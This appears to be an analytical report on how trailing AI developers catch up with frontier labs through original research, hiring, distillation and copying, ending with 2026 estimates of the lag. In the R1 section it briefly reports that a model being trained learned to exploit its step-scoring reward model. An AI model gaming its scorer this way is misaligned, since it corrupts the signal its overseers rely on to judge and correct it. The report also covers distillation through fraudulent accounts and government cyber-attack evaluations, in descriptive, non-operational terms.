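The effect is more likely to matter for a company with a large older business. Google's researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, but OpenAI used it to build a hugely popular chatbot, ChatGPT. Google earned most of its money from ads beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to look at them. This may have made Google hesitate, though it also had reason to worry about releasing a product that made mistakes. Once ChatGPT was popular, holding back no longer protected Google's business, because it risked losing searches whether or not it built its own chatbot.

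### When a follower leaps ahead and when it gives up

A developer with much to gain from a discovery may still decide that its chances are too poor to justify trying. Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole studied this problem in 1983 with models of patent races, in which companies compete to make an invention and only the winner is rewarded. If each company can see its rival's progress and the follower cannot jump ahead, even a tiny lead can decide the race. The follower drops out because it knows that the leader can respond to anything it does, and the leader can then slow down.

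The race stays competitive if the follower can leapfrog the leader and become the favourite. The follower might do this by speeding up in secret before the leader can react, or by making a lucky discovery that lets it skip a stage.

In 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers added chance to a model of a race with many stages. They found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows. A follower that falls far behind invests less, because it would need a long run of successes to win.

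Suppose that winning the race is worth 100, the leader needs one more breakthrough, the follower needs two, and each is equally likely to make the next one. The follower wins only if it makes two in a row, which has a probability of 25%, so staying in the race is worth 25 to it on average. If staying in costs 30, it should give up. But if it could instead spend the 30 on an unusual method with a 40% chance of winning in one step, that bet would be worth 40 on average, so it would be worth making even though it would probably fail. A developer far behind can therefore have good reason to try something that the leader would consider reckless.

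Frontier developers are less likely to give up than these theoretical models imply. They can see each other's released AI models but not the unreleased ones, so a developer's next release may surprise its rivals. The race also has no agreed finish line, so a company that falls behind can try again later. In the meantime, it can sell cheaper models or, as Microsoft once planned, follow a few months behind the frontier.

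The models assume that the winner can keep its invention to itself, but AI developers often cannot. In late 2024, ByteDance published Hyper-Connections, a method that widens the path carrying information between a model's layers. DeepSeek developed the idea further and used it in its V4 models, according to Zhu. In 2025, ByteDance also released Ouro, a set of small models that run the same layers several times to get more computation out of the same parameters. 邓 and 张 mention reports that GPT-6 Astra has a similar design. If those reports are right, ByteDance's discovery did not put ByteDance ahead, whether OpenAI borrowed the idea or found it independently.

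The same difficulty arises from Liang Wenfeng's claim, in a 2024 interview, that any moat created by keeping AI closed would be short-lived. That is encouraging for a company trying to catch up, but it also means a developer that overtakes the leader through a discovery may not stay ahead for long.

### DeepSeek's efficiency methods

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company whose shortage of compute led it to do original research. One of its best-known methods, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs to generate text.

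Language models process text as tokens, fragments that are often shorter than a word. To produce the next token, a model uses a mechanism called attention to determine which earlier tokens are relevant. It stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, used to judge the token's relevance, and a value, which carries its content. A large model has many attention heads that do this separately, and in the standard design each head has its own keys and values. In a long conversation, the stored keys and values can fill much of a chip's memory and limit the number of users it can serve.

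DeepSeek introduced its alternative with the V2 model in May 2024. V2 compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list, stores only that list, and recovers the information when needed. The model has 128 heads, and each key and value contains 128 numbers. Standard attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers for every token in each layer, while V2 stores 576. Other developers had saved memory by making heads share keys and values, but this often reduced quality somewhat. DeepSeek reported that its method performed better than standard attention.

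The other method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. During this stage the training program needs to know whether an answer was better or worse than expected. A common approach is to train a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the score. GRPO does without the second model. The model being trained answers the same question several times, and the program compares each score with the average for the group:

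advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average score is 0.25. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. The drawbacks are that the developer has to generate eight attempts and that the comparison provides no signal when all of them are right or all are wrong.

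DeepSeek used both methods in R1, which beat OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of its speculative figure for o1. It also warns that many claims about R1's low cost were overstated.

R1 is weaker evidence for overtaking, since OpenAI had already shown that this kind of reasoning model was possible. In an interview translated by CSET, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo described R1 as development "from 1 to 100" rather than an original breakthrough "from 0 to 1", although he thought such development could matter more. DeepSeek also published its methods, so developers with more compute could use them.

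There is some doubt about how much DeepSeek owes to its own research. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is true, DeepSeek's models may owe some of their abilities to Claude. That would not make the two methods less original, because a company cannot copy an attention design or a training algorithm from a chatbot's answers.

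### What brought Google back to the front

Unlike DeepSeek, Google overtook the leader, with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. But it had not been far behind, and had briefly led that spring.

Original research probably contributed to the better pre-training that Google credited, but it is hard to say how much. In its model card, a short technical description of Gemini 3 Pro, Google says it built a new model rather than adjusting an old one. It also describes a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. Many developers already used this design, so it cannot explain the lead by itself.

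Google had a clear advantage in compute. It trained Gemini 3 Pro on chips it designs itself, called tensor processing units, and so depended less on Nvidia than its rivals did. It did not say how much compute the model took. OpenAI's large pre-training runs of 2025 were rumoured to have disappointed, which, if true, suggests that a big budget was not enough on its own.

Google's data may have helped too. The model card lists web pages, licensed material, data from users of Google's products and text generated by other models. Few rivals have as many users to learn from. Again, Google did not say how much of this was new or how much difference it made.

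To separate these causes, Google would have to train versions of the model that differed in only one of them and publish the results. The timing is a little evidence. Google already had its own chips and vast data during the years it was behind, so better methods probably explain part of its return, unless it also greatly increased the scale of training.

### New laboratories with different methods

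Some researchers think that the leading developers are all improving much the same method, and that a newcomer could pass them by using a different one. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that an "age of scaling" was giving way to an age of research, because models still generalise much worse than people do. His company had raised about $3 billion by then, which he argued was a larger research budget than it seemed, since bigger rivals use much of their compute to serve customers.

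Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. He doubts that models trained mainly to predict text can reach human-level intelligence. His company is working on world models, which learn from data such as video to predict how a situation will change. They make these predictions in a simplified internal form, without reproducing every pixel.

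Neither company is among the leaders in the rankings of late 2026. This is weak evidence against them, because Safe Superintelligence did not set out to compete with commercial products and a world model may do badly on tests designed for language models. Both companies' strategies resemble the risky bet in the patent-race example. A laboratory that starts years behind has little chance of winning with the leader's method, so a different method can be its best option even if it will probably fail.

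### The advantages of having more compute

Epoch AI thinks developers with more compute are more likely to make discoveries faster than those with less. They can run more experiments and test their ideas at larger scales. They also benefit more from some discoveries, such as the Transformer, which saves more compute in larger training runs.

Richer developers can also pay more for talent. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Leading companies hire researchers away from their rivals, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

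ByteDance's own account supports part of this reply. Zhu said the leading laboratories may train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, perhaps half of them written by AI models. To get 100 trillion good AI-written tokens, a developer might have to generate 1,000 trillion and discard the rest. Zhu presented the 200 trillion figure as an industry guess, but if it is even roughly right, a shortage of compute limits a developer's data as well as its experiments. Zhang Chi, a former Seed researcher, also thinks the gap with American laboratories is widening, according to Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*.

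As historical evidence, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have abundant compute, developed modern language models, reasoning models and the scaling laws that predict how performance improves with more compute and data. But Epoch AI acknowledges that some of these discoveries may not have needed much compute. Google's researchers trained the larger of their original Transformer models in three and a half days on eight chips, which a university laboratory could have afforded.

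OpenAI is probably the best example of a trailing developer overtaking a leader through research. When it began building its GPT models in 2018, it was a small organisation with far fewer resources than Google. It started with imitation, taking the Transformer from Google's published work, and then found that larger versions kept improving. Its success also depended on investors, who provided billions of dollars for much more compute once the early results looked promising.

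## The case for following closely and copying

Borrowing ideas, as OpenAI did with the Transformer, is ordinary in business. In *Absorptive Capacity*, a widely cited article on how companies learn, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) repeat an older observation that most innovations come from borrowing rather than invention. A trailing developer can reasonably question paying to discover what a rival has already found.

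### What a follower saves

The leader pays for its failures as well as its successes, while a follower can skip many of the failures. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to give a model some new ability, each costs 10 to test, and there is a 40% chance that one of them works. A developer with no rival to learn from tests them one by one until it succeeds or runs out. If one method works, the developer finds it after 5.5 tests on average, at a cost of 55. If none does, it spends 100 for nothing. Its average cost is 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 100 = 82, and because it succeeds only 40% of the time, each success costs about 205. A developer that knows more pays less:

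| What the developer knows | Average cost of each success |
|---|---|
| Only the list of ten methods | 205 |
| One of the ten works | 55 |
| One of a particular three works | 20 |
| Which one works | 10 |

A follower saves the most by learning that a solution exists, which the leader reveals by releasing a product. Keeping the method secret denies followers only the smaller savings further down the table. The example may overstate the follower's advantage, though, because a developer that has tested the bad methods may understand why they failed, and that could help with its next problem.

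Followers also benefit from waiting, since chips get cheaper and training methods more efficient. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made this argument in an April 2025 interview, saying it was cheaper to wait three or six months for others to go first (NBC San Diego, *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*, 2025). He called this strategy "off-frontier" and wanted Microsoft to be "a very tight second". He thought that building the best model first was very expensive and that Microsoft had no need to duplicate the work.

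A company that comes second may not lose much revenue. Albergotti (2026), in *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI*, sees a market for models that do a job slightly worse than the best ones but run more efficiently. A follower that spends less on research can also charge less. According to Epoch AI, research costs are the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable.

This answers part of ByteDance's objection to distillation. Zhang Yiming may be right that a company that copies will struggle to take the lead, but many companies would settle for a profitable second place, at least while the leader isn't too far ahead.

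### Rebuilding a method from hints

How much of a rival's method a follower can rebuild depends on what it already knows and on how much the rival has disclosed.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, is a good example from biology. In late 2020 it easily won CASP14, a competition to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Outsiders knew that the system compared a protein with related sequences, used attention to find patterns in them, and went from sequence to shape in one trained network. But they did not know the exact architecture, the training objective or the techniques that made training work.

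A small academic team used this outline to build a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It published its paper on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published the full method, so it had worked without the missing details. Epoch AI read the two systems' average accuracy on the CASP14 proteins off a chart and got about 80% for RoseTTAFold and 90% for AlphaFold 2. It also estimates that RoseTTAFold took roughly half as much compute to train. The team had reproduced most of the result from an outline in about seven months, but it was based in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had worked on protein structure for decades.

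AI companies reproduced o1 even faster. When OpenAI announced the model in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to make the model reason at length, but it kept the details secret and hid the raw reasoning from users. Alibaba released a preview of a reasoning model, QwQ, in November. Google followed in December, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that DeepSeek still had a lot to find out. Its researchers tried a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of an answer. They found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit the scorer. They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which had helped DeepMind's AlphaGo master Go by exploring possible moves. But text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the search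 tended to get stuck.

Reinforcement learning on small models also failed. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. The researchers succeeded when they used a much larger model and rewarded it for correct final answers in the right format. The share of problems it solved on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished R1 solved 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1.

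These dates may overstate how long replication took. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had rebuilt the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, although Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so measuring from the announcement understates its head start.

R1 also drew on DeepSeek's own research. DeepSeek had published its GRPO algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1, and was already using it to improve mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek probably learned from OpenAI's announcement that this line of work deserved far more compute. It is hard to say how long it would have taken to reach the same conclusion alone.

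Leaders can also copy followers. DeepSeek published its successful method and its failed attempts, so OpenAI could read them as easily as a start-up could.

### What hired researchers bring with them

Papers usually leave out much of what researchers learn, such as which settings matter and which promising ideas did not work. Researchers take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. They are not allowed to take code or confidential documents, but they can hardly forget that an approach failed. California, where many leading American developers are based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

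In the summer of 2025, after a disappointing reception for its Llama 4 models, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It reportedly offered some of them more than $100 million. The recruits included Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and became the division's chief scientist, and Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1. They could tell Meta which experiments to run first, but they couldn't bring OpenAI's data, its training software or the colleagues who knew how to run it.

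Epoch AI still considered the outcome uncertain in April 2026. On Epoch's index that summer, about a year after the hiring campaign, Meta's best model had only reached a level that the leaders passed around the end of 2025. Outsiders cannot tell how far behind Meta would have been without the recruits, since it was also spending heavily on compute.

Cohen and Levinthal's work suggests that buying knowledge may not be enough, because a company also needs absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise valuable outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. This ability depends mostly on what the company already knows. People learn in a similar way. In one study Cohen and Levinthal cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. They also cite research showing that companies with their own research programmes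 make better use of outside information.

Research therefore produces discoveries and also helps a company understand other people's discoveries. A company that stops doing research to save money may no longer be able to copy well. Cohen and Levinthal add that a company that invests too little in a field early on may never catch up in it, because it cannot judge which new developments matter.

They also discuss "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside developments and explain them to their colleagues. A few gatekeepers are not enough if the rest of the group lacks the background to understand them. Likewise, a star researcher hired from OpenAI can explain why a training run is unstable, but only a team that already knows how to train large models can do much with the advice.

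### How distillation works

Distillation requires less understanding of the leader's methods, because the follower copies what a model can do without rebuilding the process that produced it. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. The process has four main steps:

1. The developer collects questions that cover the skills it wants, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
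2. The teacher answers each question, preferably with its working.
3. The developer removes bad answers. It can check mathematics against known solutions and run code to see whether it works.
4. The student trains on the remaining answers by predicting each token from the question and the tokens before it.

The last step resembles pre-training, but with text from the teacher instead of the web. For each answer, the training program tries to reduce this quantity:

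loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability that the student assigned to the first token of the teacher's answer, p₂ the probability it assigned to the second, and so on. A token that the student assigned a probability of 50% adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one it assigned 90% adds about 0.11. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would write.

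When Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised the term "distillation" in 2015, it meant training a student model on the teacher model's probabilities for every possible output. Suppose a teacher gives 70% to "so", 20% to "thus" and 10% to "hence". A developer that owns the teacher can train the student on all three numbers. An outside customer usually sees only the word the teacher chose, so it needs many more answers to learn the same probabilities.

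Even so, learning from a teacher model's text can be much easier than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's researchers had R1 make 16 attempts at each question during training. If a student model solves a problem only once in every 1,000 attempts, all 16 would fail about 98% of the time, and the student would learn nothing about how to solve it. A teacher that can already solve the problem provides a correct solution straight away, and the student learns from every token of it.

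Distillation also lets a developer reuse expensive work, as a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters for its November 2026 investigation, which The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Once an American model has answered a difficult question, a Chinese team can keep the answer and train on it repeatedly.

### What DeepSeek's students learned from R1

DeepSeek used R1 as a teacher for several smaller models. It trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning afterward. The table compares the Qwen students with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, mostly easier than those in AIME. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four possible answers.

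| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | Not public | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

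The students did well at mathematics, and even the smallest, which could run on a laptop, beat GPT-4o on both tests. It did much worse on GPQA, a science test on which guessing would score 25%. It kept only about a fifth of R1's advantage over guessing, while the 32B student kept about four-fifths.

The size comparison also understates the difference between teacher and student. R1, the teacher, has 671 billion parameters in total, about 20 times as many as the 32B student, although it uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

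Smaller students score lower, probably for two reasons. A small model has less room to store facts, which hurts it on science questions. It is also more likely to make a mistake at each step, and the risk adds up in long solutions. If a solution has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets the whole solution right 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it does so only 36% of the time. This may be why AIME scores fall so much faster than those on the easier MATH-500.

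A student's results depend partly on its training before distillation, as well as on its size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored slightly lower than the 32B Qwen student on AIME, at 70.0%, but higher on GPQA, at 65.2%. The two smallest Qwen students started from versions that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, which may have raised their mathematics scores and lowered their science scores.

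Guo and colleagues also tested whether a small model could do as well without distillation. A 32B Qwen model trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning reached 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, while the distilled model of the same size reached 72.6% and 62.1%. This is the best experimental evidence for copying by a developer with a fairly small model and a limited budget.

The distillation dataset was also small. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples contained about 4 billion tokens, while DeepSeek had pre-trained the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion, about 3,700 times as many. Distillation can therefore add a great deal at the end of training, but it does not replace pre-training.

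### Microsoft and xAI

Microsoft has tried to follow closely without distilling. In April 2026, Suleyman was still telling Albergotti that there was "an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier". As OpenAI's partner and investor, Microsoft could use preview versions of the best models in its own development. Albergotti thought Suleyman was partly making the best of a bad position and would surely rather lead.

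Two months later, Suleyman sounded much more ambitious. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) announced seven models that Microsoft had built itself with "zero distillation" from other companies' models, and said there were "no shortcuts to the frontier". He said in an interview, reported in *Microsoft AI CEO* (Jungco, 2026), that Microsoft had to be able to train its own models "at the absolute frontier".

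This was less of a reversal than it sounds, because Suleyman had already called long-term self-sufficiency "mission-critical" in 2025, when he was defending the off-frontier plan. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had also restricted its work on AGI until the companies revised it in October 2025, so coming second may have been only partly Microsoft's choice. The partnership also made the plan risky, because Microsoft depended on a company it had listed as a competitor since 2024.

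Microsoft says that testers in its own blind comparison preferred its main reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, to Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6. Suleyman told Semafor that his team had taken six months to match "what was state of the art just a few months ago". By his account, Microsoft had rejected distillation but was still slightly behind the frontier. If these claims are accurate, a company can follow closely without training on a rival's answers, at least if it has Microsoft's money and compute.

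Elon Musk's company xAI took the shortcut that Suleyman rejected. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI on 30 April 2026, admitted that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. It is unclear from his admission which models xAI trained this way or how much they improved. xAI has never been short of compute, so a shortage of chips cannot be the only reason developers distil, and they may also want to save time.

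### The accusations against Chinese developers

American companies and officials have mostly directed their complaints at China. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, soon after R1 appeared. In a memo to a congressional committee in February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation later that month.

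Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The complaint is that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts and broke the terms of service. OpenAI restricts customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic requires permission to do so.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) counts the exchanges with Claude that it attributes to each of five companies. The numbers are much larger than those in Anthropic's February accusations. Because the periods differ, the table also gives a daily average, calculated by assuming that "between May and July" covers all 92 days.

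| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These numbers measure how much the companies used Claude, not how much they learned from it. For example, Zhipu AI used many of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the dispute, and outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to these companies.

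Still, even a small part of Alibaba's exchanges could have given it plenty of training material. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, has suggested that an exchange in an earlier campaign might contain about 10,000 tokens. At that rate, Alibaba's exchanges would come to about 1.5 trillion tokens, nearly 400 times as many as DeepSeek used to teach its small models.

The US government has made similar claims. In July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. This doesn't quite match Anthropic's September account, which says the campaigns the company traced were aimed at Claude Opus, a less advanced model than Fable 5. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that three American agencies, including the FBI,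 said in a joint warning in September that distillation had significantly shortened Chinese companies' development times and cut their training costs.

China's commerce ministry rejects the accusations. In July it accused Washington of double standards and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September it called distillation a neutral technique that developers around the world use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). Musk's testimony supports the claim that American companies distil their rivals' models. There is less evidence that they distil Chinese models, although Epoch AI mentions unconfirmed suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek. Neither claim, even if true, would refute the allegation of fraud.

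Reuters found evidence that doesn't depend on either government. Its journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 of o1's answers and turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. Alibaba's own researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training data for smaller Qwen models.

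These documents show that Chinese researchers trained models on American output, often openly. They are weaker evidence for the secret, industrial-scale campaigns that Anthropic describes, since 5,000 answers is far fewer than 151 million exchanges. The government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but The Straits Times notes that they do not tell companies to distil American models.

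Other signs of copying are harder to interpret. Hindustan Times mentions that Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but a model could pick this up from the web. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to pre-train R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but say that DeepSeek did not deliberately include such text during the final phase of pre-training. As AI-written text makes up more of the web, every developer will probably distil its rivals' models a little by accident.

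The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### What copying cannot supply

Distillation works best for narrow skills. Based on the models distilled from R1, Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the pre-training compute a developer needs by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only by a factor of several on GPQA. The reduction for a broad range of skills is probably closer to the GPQA figure. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distilled from its larger models, come close to the larger ones in head-to-head comparisons but are often worse at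 recalling facts.

A distilling company also depends on access to a better model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to TechInformed. But the strongest model may not be available. Anthropic has kept Mythos 5 from the general public and says it has seen no attempts to distil it. Followers without access would have to learn from a weaker model while the leader used the stronger one in its own research.

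The Shanghai team that trained on o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs. Other Chinese researchers told Hindustan Times that if AI systems begin to build their own successors, this may require sophisticated infrastructure that a company focused on distillation would lack.

The most immediate gap that distillation leaves is in reinforcement learning. A model trained only on polished solutions has had little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which matters in long tasks such as fixing a large program. A company that distils therefore still needs to do its own reinforcement learning, which takes a great deal of compute. American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for such techniques, up from about a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan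 Times.

DeepSeek's researchers reached a similar conclusion. They found that distillation was effective and took little compute, and they expected that adding reinforcement learning would substantially improve their small models. But they thought further advances might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The small models could learn from R1 only because DeepSeek had already done the more compute-intensive work of training it.

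## How quickly trailing developers catch up, and by which route

We need to know how far behind a trailing developer is to judge how much copying helps it. Estimates published in 2026 put the best followers between just over one month and ten months behind the frontier, and much of this spread comes from differences in how the gap is measured. Nearly all the estimates concern Chinese or open-weight models, although several American companies and a well-known French one are also trying to catch up.

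### Three ways to measure a lag

The broadest method uses an index that combines many tests. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model on its Capabilities Index, finds the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better, and counts the days since then. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to beat that score, on 18 November 2025, so a strict count gives a lag of five months. But Gemini 3 Pro scored less than two points higher, which could be chance. If we treat the two models as equal, the count starts on 11 December, when OpenAI released a better model, and the lag drops to a little over four months.

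The average lag Epoch found for January to May 2026 was four months under the lenient rule and six under the strict one. The average difference in score was 8 points. By scaling01's estimate, OpenAI gains about 14 points a year on this index and Anthropic about 18, not counting Mythos Preview. At those rates, gaining 8 points takes five to seven months, which is closer to the strict figure.

Another method is to measure the lag on each benchmark separately. *How far behind are open models* measures the time between a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same. Its roughly 110 measurements come from 17 benchmarks. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 passed in January 2025, so each counts as a lag of 4.3 months.

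The remaining method measures how long followers took to match one landmark model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also start from o1-preview. They combine several benchmarks into one score and find that open-weight models did not match o1-preview until 8.5 months later, when DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025. The lag roughly doubles if the follower has to match the leader's average instead of passing it on some tests.

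All three methods measure the lag, but the catch-up time can only be forecast. In July 2026, scaling01 put the Chinese lag on Epoch's index at about five months, but extended the trend lines and forecast that Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it.

### The estimates since late 2025

Two government bodies also test Chinese models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model that Zhipu AI released in June. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested both models' ability to attack computer systems and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and found a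 shorter lag for GLM-5.2 than either government body did.

Later figures are less favourable to trailing developers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two findings from the autumn, one on cyber skills and one on reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

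| Date | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models on Epoch's index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models on Epoch's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models on 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
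| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 4.4–5.3 on Epoch's |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Time to match the first models good at long tasks | 4.8–6 months |
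| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models on furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6–7 months |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese models in general | Up to 9 months (a projection) |

All of these except the last are based on test scores. The last, the nine months from Tom's Hardware, was a guess made in November about the future gap, though it may turn out to be right. Tom's Hardware started from a September estimate by Mozilla of three to six months and added the time it expected Chinese companies to lose because of tighter rules on rented chips and better defences against distillation. It also mentions an Epoch report of a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which is probably Epoch's October finding about cyber skills alone.

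### Why the same model can have several lags

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it immediately ranked first in front-end coding on Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this result with the estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead that had reassured American officials.

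Kimi K3 was much weaker elsewhere. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. Its position on the Artificial Analysis index made it look stronger overall than it was, because tasks for AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the index, and Moonshot had concentrated on similar skills. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, none tested cyber skills, long documents or serious mathematics.

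A week after the launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave results for a benchmark in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. The best American models gained full control on an average of 20, and Kimi K3 on none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models got past step 28. For a government worried about cyberattacks, these figures matter more than Kimi K3's place on Arena, though they would tell a company little about which model should build its website.

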